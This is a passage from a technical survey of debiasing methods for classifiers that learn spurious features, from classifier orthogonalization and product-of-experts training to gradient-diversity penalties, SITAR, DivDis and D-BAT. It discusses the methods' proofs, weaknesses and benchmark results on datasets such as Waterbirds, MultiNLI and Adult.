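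Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, analysed training methods that use the same quotient. For two equally common classes, they proved that the division reverses an ideal full classifier's answer exactly when the biased model gives that answer a higher probability than the full classifier does. They also proved that once the biased model's calibration error passes a threshold, any further increase makes the debiased answers worse.

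### Reweighting instead of dividing

Xu and colleagues describe a second way to obtain the orthogonal classifier, called importance sampling. It trains a classifier from scratch and multiplies the loss on each example by

P(y) / w₁(y)

where y is the example's true label. An ideal classifier trained this way is the same as the one obtained by division. These are also the weights that Makar and D'Amour used, with the biased model's probability in place of a recorded bias feature.

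The weights' high variance is a problem. With two equally common classes and a biased model that is right 95% of the time, bias-aligned examples have a weight of 0.53 and bias-conflicting ones a weight of 10. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is 5.3. If the biased model is right 99.5% of the time, the weights are about 0.5 and 100, and the average squared weight is 50. A few bias-conflicting examples then largely determine the update for any batch that contains them, and many small batches contain none.

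Xu's group proved that the variance of the weighted loss grows linearly with a measure of how much Z₁'s distribution within each class differs from its overall distribution. On coloured digits, importance sampling's test loss rose sharply as this difference grew and as they increased the learning rate. The division method's test loss stayed about the same.

Even perfect reweighting can fail when the input mixes the core and bias features. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example whose input is two noisy measurements, of y − z and y + z, where y is the label and z the bias feature. After reweighting has made z unrelated to y, the measurement of y + z still rises with y, so a classifier will use it. If z is later close to −2y, the same measurement falls as y rises. The sum of the two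 measurements is safe to use because z cancels out. The example violates the definition of orthogonal variables because the input doesn't determine z exactly. Puli and colleagues propose reweighting the data and also looking for features that, once known, leave z with nothing to add about the label.

Division avoids large weights, but it can only be as good as the full classifier. Xu's group give a bound on the loss from training that classifier on limited data. With high probability, the result is close to that of the best full classifier of the same type. The permitted gap shrinks as the number of examples grows. It is larger for more flexible types of network and for data in which some inputs are very rare in one of the classes, as happens under strong bias. The bound doesn't show that the best full classifier uses the core feature, and it takes the biased model as given.

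One step in the proof is also doubtful. It assumes that a reweighted average of the classifier's errors is at most a fixed multiple of the plain average, but positive and negative errors can cancel in the plain average without cancelling in the reweighted one. The bound's exact form is therefore uncertain, though a better full classifier should give a better result.

### Where the biased model comes from

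The method needs a biased model that uses Z₁ and nothing else. If the biased model has also learned something about the core feature, the division removes that too. Xu and colleagues obtained their biased models in different ways:

| Experiment | What the biased model uses | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Style transfer, "oracle" version | Digit colour, or facial features linked to gender | Trained it on a separate dataset where only this feature separates the classes |
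| Style transfer, other versions | The same | Trained it on two datasets, with methods that favour features whose link to the class stays the same in both |
| Domain adaptation | The task label | Counted how often each label occurs in each domain |
| Fairness | Gender or age | Counted how often each outcome occurs in each group |

Unlike in ReBias and CMID, none of these biased models is a network trained only on the biased data. The oracle version requires data in which the other feature has been balanced, which is a kind of unbiased reference. The domain generalization versions train on two datasets and require the strength of the bias to differ between them. In the digit experiment, for example, digit colour was equally informative in both datasets, but background colour was less informative in one. Counting requires data in which the attribute has been recorded.

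### Fairness results

The fairness experiments are closest to ordinary debiasing. In them, the biased model predicts the outcome from the protected attribute alone, and an orthogonal classifier satisfies equalized odds if a suitable Z₂ exists.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and that 30% of the men and 10% of the women have high incomes. The full classifier gives one man and one woman a 0.40 probability of a high income. We divide the probabilities of high and low income by their rates in the person's group, multiply by their overall rates (20% and 80%), and rescale the results to sum to 1. This lowers the man's probability of a high income to 0.28 and raises the woman's to 0.60. The woman's other characteristics must be stronger evidence of a high income, because they brought her to the same probability from a lower starting point.

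Xu's group tested the method on two standard datasets. Adult contains census records, with income as the outcome and gender as the protected attribute. German credit contains records of loan applicants, with credit risk as the outcome and age as the protected attribute. They compared the method with LAFTR, which uses adversarial debiasing; L-MIFR, which limits the mutual information between the features and the protected attribute; and a version of ReBias. The number after each method's name is the strength of its penalty. The parity gap is the violation of demographic parity, and the odds gap is the violation of equalized odds. Lower is better for both.

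| Method | Adult: accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap | German: accuracy | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 84.5% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 76.0% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| LAFTR, 0.1 | 84.2% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 73.0% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| LAFTR, 0.5 | 84.0% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 72.7% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| L-MIFR, 0.05 | 81.6% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 75.6% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| L-MIFR, 0.1 | 82.0% | 0.06 | 0.16 | 75.8% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
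| ReBias, 50 | 84.4% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 75.0% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| ReBias, 100 | 84.3% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 73.0% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Orthogonal classifier | 81.6% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 75.4% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

On Adult, the orthogonal classifier reduces the odds gap from 0.20 to 0.12, but accuracy falls from 84.5% to 81.6%. LAFTR at the higher setting is clearly better, with the same parity gap, a smaller odds gap and an accuracy of 84.0%. Some loss of accuracy is expected when the test data have the same link between gender and income as the training data, but LAFTR's result shows that a loss of nearly three points isn't necessary.

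The method does better on German credit, where it nearly halves the odds gap and lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points. L-MIFR at the lower setting still matches or slightly beats it on every measure. The dataset has only 1,000 records, so small differences between methods mean little.

In their comparison with ReBias, Xu and colleagues replaced the biased network with the protected attribute itself, and penalized the dependence between the attribute and the main network's features. The comparison therefore doesn't test ReBias as Bahng's group designed it.

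In theory the odds gap should be zero, but it isn't, either because the full classifier's probabilities are inaccurate or because the assumption about the data fails. The second explanation is plausible for Adult, which records marital status and occupation. These probably differ between men and women with similar incomes, and the remaining information may not separate neatly from gender.

The correction's main advantage is convenience, since it applies to any existing classifier, involves no further training and has no penalty strength to tune. But it needs the biased model's output for every new case, so whoever uses the fairness version must know each person's gender or age when making the decision.

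### Style transfer and domain adaptation

The other experiments use the orthogonal classifier to guide the training of a different network. In style transfer, a network learns to turn images of one kind into images of another. Xu's group took photographs of men without blond hair and women with blond hair, and tried to change the gendered facial features while keeping the hair colour. A standard method, CycleGAN, kept the hair colour in 16.8% of images. An orthogonal classifier based on the oracle data raised this to 57.4%, compared with 40.6% for importance sampling. The versions trained on two datasets reached between 42.9% and 56.5%. The method worked much better on digits with coloured backgrounds, where it kept the background in 91% to 100% of images, up from 14.3%.

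In domain adaptation, a classifier trains on labelled images from one source and is used on unlabelled images from another. A common approach trains the network's features so that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish the two sources. This is harmful when the classes occur in different proportions in each source, because the features then can't reflect real differences between them. Xu and colleagues divided the discriminator's probabilities by those expected from the class proportions alone, using the network's predictions as labels for the unlabelled source. Accuracy rose in all seven tests, by 0.3 to 9 points.

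These results show that the division can isolate one factor of variation, at least on simple images. They are weaker evidence that it can correct a biased image classifier, because none of the experiments measured worst-group accuracy on a dataset such as Waterbirds.

### Product of experts: the same algebra during training

Language researchers had already built the same quotient into training, in a method called product of experts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, proposed it independently. Their main task was natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, pairs that share many words are usually labelled as implications, so networks learn to count shared words. The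 method has three steps:

1. Train a biased model on features known to be misleading, such as how many words the sentences share, and freeze it.
2. Train the main model. For each example, multiply its probability for each class by the biased model's, rescale the products to add up to 1, and compute the loss from the result. Update only the main model.
3. At test time, use the main model alone.

The loss is lowest when the product matches the true P(Y | X). If the biased model gives 0.90 and the true probability is 0.97, the main model has to output 0.78, just as in the division. Clark and colleagues derive the method from the same conditional independence assumption. Their formula leaves out the class shares because the classes were about equally common in some of their tasks, and they wanted to remove the effect of class frequency in others.

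During training, the product reduces the influence of examples that the biased model gets right. Suppose there are two classes, the main model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the biased model gives its preferred class 0.95. The product then also gives that class 0.95. The error that drives the update is 0.05 if the class is correct (a bias-aligned example) and 0.95, or 19 times as large, if it is wrong (a bias-conflicting example). He, Zha and Wang show that an example has no effect if the biased model is certain and correct, and its ordinary effect if the biased model's output is uniform.

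Classifier orthogonalization divides the outputs, so it can only reweigh what the full classifier has already learned. Product-of-experts training can push the main model to learn features that a vanilla model would ignore, which is the main practical difference between the two methods. It also produces a classifier that doesn't need the biased model at test time. But it requires training a new network for every biased model, and it leaves less data to learn from because easy examples contribute little to training.

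Both methods still need some bias-conflicting examples. He, Zha and Wang inserted a class name into each training pair, using the correct name at a chosen rate and a random one otherwise. When 90% of training pairs contained the correct name, vanilla models lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data with random names, while the debiased models lost at most about 5. When every training pair contained the correct name, both kinds of model did no better than chance.

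### How product-of-experts training performs

Clark and colleagues compared the method with a simple reweighting scheme, which weights each example by one minus the probability the biased model assigns to the right answer. All the tests below use data on which the bias is misleading or uninformative.

| Test | Vanilla | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI with an added token that matched the label 80% of the time in training | 69.4 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
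| MultiNLI with an added token that matched the label 3% of the time in training | 68.1 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| HANS, sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 62.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 |
| Questions about passages with a distracting sentence | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 |
| Questions about images, with the usual answers changed | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 |

The scores are accuracies, except for F1 in the fourth row. The method helps in every test, but the gain on questions about images is tiny. Simple reweighting fails in the second row because the token there rules out one of the three classes. The biased model therefore gives the right answer a probability of about one half on nearly every example, so the weights are almost all the same. Multiplying the probabilities still works because it uses the biased model's whole prediction.

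Clark and colleagues also built a test in which conditional independence fails. A token at the start of each sentence usually matched the label, and a token at the end showed whether the first was reliable. The biased model was given only the first token. When the second token showed that the first was random, an unbiased model would have assigned the first token's class a probability of about 33%. The debiased model assigned it 22.5% on average, and the formula alone would give only about 6% for a model with no other evidence. The debiased model had learned in training to offset the biased model's error, and it continued to do so at test time, when the biased model had been removed.

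As a remedy, Clark's group proposed LearnedMixin, in which the main model learns how much weight to give the biased model's prediction for each example. It gave the indicated class 34.5%. But the main model can also learn to give that prediction no weight, which switches off the debiasing. The group added a penalty to prevent this and chose its strength on the test data, so that version's scores are probably too high.

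The information the biased model captures matters as much here as in CMID. He, Zha and Wang built one biased model from hand-picked features such as word overlap and negation. Debiasing with it raised a BERT model's F1 score from 7.8 to 70.9 on HANS pairs whose sentences share words but where the first doesn't imply the second, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell only from 84.5% to 81.7%. Another biased model, which used all the words of both sentences but not their order, scored 66.1% on MultiNLI by itself, so it must have captured a lot of legitimate meaning. When they used it to debias a small network that also ignores word order, accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, since the biased model had already captured most of what the small network could learn.

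Calibrating the biased model also helps. Xiong and colleagues adjusted its probabilities before the main training. On a fact-checking dataset whose claims contain telltale words, this cut the calibration error from 7.1 to 1.7. Accuracy on a test set with the telltale words removed was 56.5% for a standard model, 62.0% with product-of-experts training, and 65.9% when calibration was added. On images the improvements were inconsistent. Xiong's group suggest that image labels are less ambiguous than judgements about sentences, so errors in the biased model's confidence change fewer answers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses the method, adjusting the biased model's confidence with a dynamic weighting function.

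Neither classifier orthogonalization nor product-of-experts training makes the network's internal features independent of the bias. Classifier orthogonalization doesn't change the features, and product-of-experts training can make the bias easier to detect from them. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a linear classifier on the internal features of BERT models to detect whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. Its accuracy was 88.8% for vanilla models and 91.7% for models trained with a product of experts, even though the product-of-experts models did better on the misleading HANS pairs (65.3% accuracy, up from 38.9%). They found the same pattern with other debiasing methods. One possible reason is that a network has to detect word overlap before it can discount it.

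## Making input gradients or explanations orthogonal

The methods above act on a predictor's outputs or internal features across a set of examples. Another group constrains how the predictor responds to changes in its input. These methods extend orthogonality from linear classifiers to neural networks by using the gradient at each input in place of a single weight vector.

### Penalizing aligned gradients

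The input gradient of a score f is the list of its partial derivatives:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

Each entry of the input gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one input number changes and the others stay fixed. A linear classifier's gradient is its weight vector at every input, while a nonlinear function's gradient can vary between inputs. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁). At the input (3, 0) this equals (0, 3), so the score changes only with x₂.

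Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a whole collection of classifiers on the same data and penalize them for having similar gradients. For classifiers g_i and g_j and a training example h, the penalty is the dot product

δ_ij(h) = ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

where each gradient is that of the classifier's highest class score. The example h can be an image's pixels or its features from a network that all the classifiers share. The full objective adds up the classification losses and the penalties for every pair of classifiers at every training example:

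Σ_i loss(g_i) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k δ_ij(h_k)

This approach doesn't require the user to supply a biased model. Because of simplicity bias, ordinary training tends to find a classifier that relies on simple features, so classifiers that differ from it should use more complex ones.

The penalty works on gradients because they determine what a classifier does near the training data. Close to a training example h₀, its score is approximately

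g(h) ≈ g(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇g(h₀)

The classification loss makes all the classifiers agree on the first term. If their gradients differ, their predictions diverge as inputs move away from the training examples, which is where a bias feature stops being reliable.

The dot product is an imperfect measure of difference. Because it isn't squared, the objective as written rewards gradients that point in opposite directions more than orthogonal ones. A classifier can also reduce the penalty by making its gradients smaller, a side effect that Teney and colleagues acknowledge.

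### The collage experiment

Teney's group tested whether the penalty uncovers neglected features by extending the digit-and-photograph images of Shah's group to four blocks, one each from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Each block shows one of two classes, and all four blocks predict the label in the training set. Each of the four test sets randomizes every block but one.

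The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set, where 50% is chance. The top row comes from networks trained on images in which only that block predicts the label.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this block predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 models, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models, dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
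| 8 models, gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models, gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models, gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Without the penalty, all 32 models relied on the handwritten digit, even though they started from different random weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, barely helped. With the penalty, each of the other blocks was learned by some of the models, and a typical model did well on only one test set. The CIFAR-10 block remained the hardest to learn, even with 96 models.

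The collages suit this method unusually well because the classifiers work directly on pixels and each feature has its own region of the image. Classifiers that use different features therefore have nearly orthogonal gradients. In a photograph of a face, by contrast, age and gender affect many of the same pixels.

### Leaving the outside information until model selection

The gains were smaller on BAR, a set of photographs of six activities. Each activity has a typical setting in the training set, such as climbing on rock, and a different one in the test set, such as climbing on ice. Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on features from a frozen ResNet-50. The penalty raised their average accuracy from 62.0% to 64.4%, and the accuracy of the best one from 64.9% to 67.1%. But penalizing only the size of each classifier's gradients raised the best accuracy to 67.0%, so this experiment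 gives little evidence that making the gradients differ helps.

Nothing in BAR's training data shows that the task is to recognize activities rather than places. Teney's group accept that a method needs outside information to determine this, but they argue that the information can be supplied after training. Their method trains a varied collection of models on ordinary labelled data, and the user then picks one.

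An ordinary validation set is no use for this choice, because a model that relies on the bias feature does well on it. The user needs something that distinguishes the core feature from the bias feature:

- a small labelled set from different conditions, such as activities in unfamiliar places;
- pairs of examples that differ only in a feature that matters, or only in one that doesn't;
- an expert who inspects the gradients to see which part of the image each model uses.

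This is more flexible than recording a bias label for every training image, but it still requires an unbiased reference. In the experiments, the "best" model is the one with the highest accuracy on the test set itself, so the results show what a perfect selection procedure could achieve.

How close a real procedure would come depends on how much the models differ. In the collages, a few dozen images would be enough to distinguish a model with 82% accuracy from one with 50%. In BAR, the best model is only 2.7 points more accurate than the average of its collection. An accuracy of 65% measured on 100 images has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so choosing with a small validation set could easily lead to the wrong model.

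One experiment suggests that the selected models are better in general and didn't just score well on one test set by chance. Teney and colleagues trained models on photographs, cartoons and sketches, and chose the one that did best on paintings. They then used it to detect horses and people in a separate photograph dataset. Its average AUROC was 79.7%, against 74.6% for a model chosen the same way from a set trained without the penalty.

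The collection may not contain a good model. If the collection is too small, each model may mix core and bias features. If it is too large, several models may each learn only part of the core feature.

### DeFI: a student that avoids its teacher's explanations

DeFI ("decorrelating feature influence") uses a specific biased model and compares explanations instead of raw gradients. Du, Tang and colleagues developed it to make classifiers fairer, and described it in *Towards Debiasing DNN Models from Spurious Feature Influence*. Every training example needs a label for the protected attribute, such as gender, but the classifier doesn't need that label once it is in use.

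The biased model, or teacher, learns in two stages. Its first part learns to predict the protected attribute from the input, with only one output per attribute value. Its second part learns to predict the task label from those outputs alone. If the task is to tell angry sentences from joyful ones, the teacher might use words such as "woman" or "brother" to predict the person's gender, then predict the emotion from the gender.

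The student is an ordinary classifier with an extra penalty on the inner product of its attributions and the teacher's. An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. DeFI computes attributions with integrated gradients:

attribution of x_j = (x_j − b_j) × average of ∂f/∂x_j on the straight line from b to x

Here b is a baseline input, usually all zeros, and the average runs over 50 points. For text, DeFI turns the gradients for each word into a single non-negative number, so the inner product is zero only if the student and teacher give weight to entirely different words.

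A second loss adapts product-of-experts training by raising the teacher's probabilities to a small power, which weakens the teacher's influence. Without this change, the teacher caused the student to discriminate against the group that had previously been favoured.

The next table shows what each loss contributes on MEPS, a medical dataset where the task is to predict who will use a lot of healthcare and the protected attribute is race. The parity ratio compares the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and 1 means equal rates. The odds gap adds the differences between the two groups in true-positive rate and in false-positive rate, and 0 is ideal.

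| Version | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 86.5% | 0.857 | −0.243 |
| Attribution penalty only | 84.3% | 0.956 | −0.078 |
| Product of experts only | 86.0% | 0.938 | −0.063 |
| Both | 84.6% | 0.950 | −0.070 |

The attribution penalty clearly makes the predictions fairer, but the product of experts alone gives a smaller odds gap and loses less accuracy. It is unclear why the product of experts works so well, since the teacher should have had little influence. On this dataset, the teacher's odds were raised to the power 0.06, which reduces odds of 9 to 1 to about 1.14 to 1.

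DeFI also improved fairness on census records, criminal records and a set of emotional sentences. Accuracy fell on the census and criminal records, where the protected attribute also predicts the label in the test data, but rose on the sentences, where Du and colleagues had added the bias only to the training set. On the sentences, the average ratio of the weight on gendered words to the weight on emotional words fell from 0.35 to 0.05. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeFI trains the student to have low attributions on those gendered words.

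Removing one bias can strengthen another. When Du's group used a teacher for race on MEPS, the odds gap for gender widened from −0.076 to −0.095. Adding a second teacher for gender reduced the gap to −0.036 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Comparing weights instead

Two related methods apply orthogonality to a network's weights. *CosFairNet* (Dwivedi, Kumari and Kurmi, 2024) trains a biased and a debiased network with the same architecture side by side. The biased network's loss emphasizes examples it already fits well. The debiased network's loss gives extra weight to examples the biased network fits poorly, as in *Learning from Failure*. After each ordinary update, a second update makes the weights in the debiased network's early layers more similar to the biased network's, and those in its later layers less similar, as measured by cosine similarity. The reasoning is that both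 networks need to detect the same edges and colours but should use them differently.

On bFFHQ with 99.5% bias-aligned faces, CosFairNet got 83.2% of bias-conflicting faces right, compared with 65.2% for *Learning from Failure* and 55.6% for a vanilla model. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weight constraints, because Dwivedi and colleagues didn't test their reweighting without either constraint. On coloured digits with a 99% match rate, CosFairNet scored 76.6% with only the early-layer constraint, 77.9% with only the later-layer one and 78.0% with both. *Learning from Failure*, which uses similar reweighting, scored 72.9% on the same data.

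UBNet relies less on a separate biased model. Jeon, Kim and colleagues, in *A Conservative Approach for Unbiased Learning on Unknown Biases*, found that a gender classifier's last layer depended much more on hair length than its earlier layers did. UBNet therefore freezes a vanilla network, takes features from five depths, processes each set separately and averages the five predictions. Each column of θ contains the weights for one depth, and a regularizer, ½‖θᵀθ − I‖², pushes these columns to be orthogonal.

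Jeon and colleagues trained networks on faces of long-haired women and short-haired men, plus a few with the opposite combinations. On the opposite combinations, the vanilla network scored 51.2%, ReBias 55.6% and UBNet 58.2%. In the ablation, most of the gain came from using features from all depths, which raised accuracy from 52.9% to 56.1%. Adding separate processing raised it to 56.8%, and adding the orthogonal regularizer raised it to 58.2%. UBNet scored 91.5% on Bahng's texture-cluster average, one point above ReBias, without assuming that the bias was texture.

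Weights are a poor guide to what a network computes, because two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Input gradients are the same for identical functions, but they depend on how the input represents the features.

### Orthogonal gradients without independence, and the reverse

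Suppose a core feature c and a bias feature b are independent given the label, each with variance 1 within a class. The network doesn't receive them directly. Its inputs are

x₁ = c − b and x₂ = b

The biased model outputs b, which is x₂, so its gradient is (0, 1). Compare two possible new predictors:

| New predictor | Gradient | Dot product with (0, 1) | Correlation with b within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
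| x₁ + x₂ = c | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ = c − b | (1, 0) | 0 | −0.71 |

Orthogonal gradients are neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. The predictor that outputs c is conditionally independent of the biased model, although their gradients aren't orthogonal. The predictor that outputs x₁ has a gradient orthogonal to the biased model's but still depends on b. A gradient penalty would favour this second predictor. If c and b differ equally between the classes, the subtraction in x₁ cancels the difference, so x₁ carries no information about the label.

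Increasing x₂ while keeping x₁ fixed changes both features, so a gradient penalty trains the new predictor to ignore that combined change rather than a change in b alone.

Xu and colleagues made this point with a more general example, in which the input is a possibly non-linear mixture of two orthogonal random variables. They proved that the gradients of the two ideal classifiers are orthogonal only in a special case. They also showed that a loss with a gradient penalty can be lower for a classifier that reuses part of the biased model's variable than for one that doesn't. If the matrix in their numerical example is transposed, as the chain rule requires, the biased model adds up three numbers and the other classifier adds up two of them. The gradients are exactly orthogonal, but the two sums have a correlation of 0.82 within each class.

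So gradient penalties should work best when each feature has its own inputs, as in the collages. When the inputs mix the features, it makes sense to separate the features before applying the penalty.

### SITAR: flattening the classifier along suspicious dimensions

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, try to do this with a method called SITAR. It uses neither a biased model nor bias labels, and has three steps:

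1. Train a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. A penalty encourages each number, or latent dimension, to represent a separate feature.
2. For each dimension j, compute v_j, the absolute correlation between its value and the label.
3. Add random noise to each dimension in proportion to v_j. Train a classifier to predict the label from the noisy values and to give nearly the same output with and without the noise.

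All three happen together during training, with the correlations recomputed for every batch. For small noise of strength α, Pal and colleagues prove that the classifier's loss is approximately

ordinary loss + α² Σ_j v_j² × (squared sensitivity to dimension j + a curvature term)

A dimension whose correlation with the label is 0.8 gets 16 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.2, so the classifier becomes least sensitive to the dimensions that correlate most with the label.

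SITAR thus assumes that bias features correlate more strongly with the label than core features do. If a one-dimensional core feature predicts the label better than the bias feature, SITAR suppresses the core feature more. With two equally common classes, a yes-or-no feature that matches the label at rate p has a correlation of 2p − 1 with it. A core feature that always matches the label would have a correlation of 1, and a bias feature that matches it 90% of the time would have a correlation of 0.8, so the core feature would get the larger penalty.

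The method's main test, on coloured digits, avoids this situation because 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. The digit's shape therefore has a correlation of at most about 0.5 with the label, while colour has a correlation of 0.8 when it matches the label 90% of the time. The table gives accuracy on test data where the link between colour and label is reversed.

| Match rate between colour and label in training | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
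|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 73.8% | 66.7% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| SITAR | 69.9% | 70.2% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

SITAR is close to the 75% maximum throughout, even when the training set contains no bias-conflicting images. At a match rate of 70%, colour's correlation with the label is only 0.4, lower than shape's, but SITAR still works, probably because shape takes up several latent dimensions that each correlate only weakly with the label. When colour carries no information, SITAR does about four points worse than the vanilla model, which suggests that the noise suppresses some of the core feature.

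The method also depends on the β-VAE separating the features. Pal's group trained on photographs with no bias-conflicting examples in the training or validation set. SITAR raised worst-group accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9% when the task was to recognize blond hair, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% on Waterbirds, which is still below chance. The group attributes the small gain on Waterbirds to the β-VAE having difficulty separating the bird from a complex background when it works from pixels.

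SITAR reached 87.3% on Waterbirds, slightly above JTT's 86.7%, when it started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and used the standard training set. But that training set includes bias-conflicting birds, and Pal and colleagues chose the model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires bias labels.

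## DivDis and D-BAT: separating predictors on unlabelled data

Suppose every waterbird in a training set appears over water and every landbird over land. A classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background give the same answer on every training image, so neither training error nor validation data from the same source can distinguish them. CMID's penalty can't either, since the background never varies within a class. Because of simplicity bias, training then usually produces the classifier that uses the background.

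In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe the problem using the set of all predictors whose average loss on data like the training set is at most a small ε. Any two of these predictors give nearly the same answers on such data but can differ a lot elsewhere. Adding a few bias-conflicting examples doesn't change this much, because they barely affect the average loss.

Unlabelled data in which birds and backgrounds appear in all combinations can separate a classifier that uses the bird from one that uses the background. The two give different answers for a waterbird on land, so a training method can check that it has found two different rules without knowing which is right. DivDis and D-BAT both train predictors that fit the labelled data but differ on unlabelled data. DivDis trains them to make independent predictions, while D-BAT trains them to disagree.

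### DivDis: independent heads and a few labels

DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", trains one network with several final layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers. Each head f_i is a separate classifier. The loss is

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i; f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i D(P(f_i) ‖ P(Y))

- **L(f_i)** is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled data.
- **I(f_i; f_j)** is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. The aim is marginal independence, since there are no labels to condition on.
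- **D(P(f_i) ‖ P(Y))** measures how far a head's mix of answers on the unlabelled data is from an expected mix, usually that of the training labels. Without this term, a head could answer "waterbird" for every unlabelled photograph. A constant answer is independent of everything, so the second term would be zero.

The user doesn't supply a biased model. If one head learns the background, the second term pushes the others away from it.

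Choosing a head then requires outside information. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top few, and the head that gets the most of them right is kept. By default, Lee and colleagues used two heads and 16 labels. Labelling randomly chosen images also works but wastes labels on images where the heads agree. A person can also choose a head without labelling any images, by inspecting which part of a training image each head responds to.

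### D-BAT: disagreeing with an earlier model

D-BAT stands for "diversity-by-disagreement training". Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed it at about the same time as DivDis. It trains separate networks one after another. The first is a vanilla model, which serves as the biased model. For a task with two classes, 0 and 1, the second minimizes

classification loss + α × average of −log[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

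where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for an unlabelled image and α sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. If the second does too, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1, the bracket is 0.82 and the penalty is only 0.20. With more than two classes, D-BAT compares the class that one model predicts with all the other classes combined.

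The method rests on a worst-case argument. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that at least one rule that fits the training data also labels the unlabelled images correctly. The first model's error on those images is then no greater than its disagreement with the fitting rule that differs from it most. The method searches for that rule by training a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible. The argument bounds the first model's error, but it doesn't show that the rule that disagrees most is the right one.

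"Agree to Disagree", the D-BAT paper, also covers a simple case in which two yes-or-no features, such as colour and shape, both predict the label perfectly in training. It proves that if the first model uses only colour, the second learns to use only shape. The proof requires unlabelled data with combinations of colour and shape that never occur in training.

### Disagreement is not independence

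Lee's group decided against simply rewarding disagreement because a classifier and its opposite disagree on every image but use the same feature. The table shows how two predictors could classify 100 unlabelled photographs if each labels half of them "waterbird".

| | Second predictor: "waterbird" | Second predictor: "landbird" |
|---|---|---|
| **Always disagree** | | |
| First predictor: "waterbird" | 0 | 50 |
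| First predictor: "landbird" | 50 | 0 |
| **Independent** | | |
| First predictor: "waterbird" | 25 | 25 |
| First predictor: "landbird" | 25 | 25 |

In the top half, each predictor's answer determines the other's, so their mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit, the maximum for two yes-or-no answers. In the bottom half, the predictors agree on 50 photographs and their mutual information is zero. Two identical predictors would also have one bit of mutual information, so DivDis penalizes predictors that always agree as much as predictors that always disagree, whereas D-BAT penalizes agreement and rewards disagreement.

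D-BAT's second model can reverse the first model's answers on only the unlabelled images if it can tell them from the training images, for instance because they came from a different camera. The training labels are meant to stop the second model from becoming the opposite of the first, but they penalise reversed answers only on the training images. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature.

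### DivDis's experiments

Lee and colleagues removed all the bias-conflicting photographs from the Waterbirds training set and used the original validation images as unlabelled data. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Two ordinary networks reached 34.8%, and two networks trained with the gradient penalty from Teney's group reached 33.4%, although that method normally trains dozens of models. Applying DivDis's selection step to the ordinary networks gave 36.0%, so the extra labels used in that step can't by themselves explain DivDis's higher accuracy.

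With 4 labelled target images, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128. One added the labelled images to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. Neither used the unlabelled images, so the comparison mostly shows how valuable those images are. On the stacked digits and vehicles from Shah's group, DivDis scored over 75%, while a vanilla model, JTT and Group DRO did no better than chance, and one well-chosen label was enough to pick the right head.

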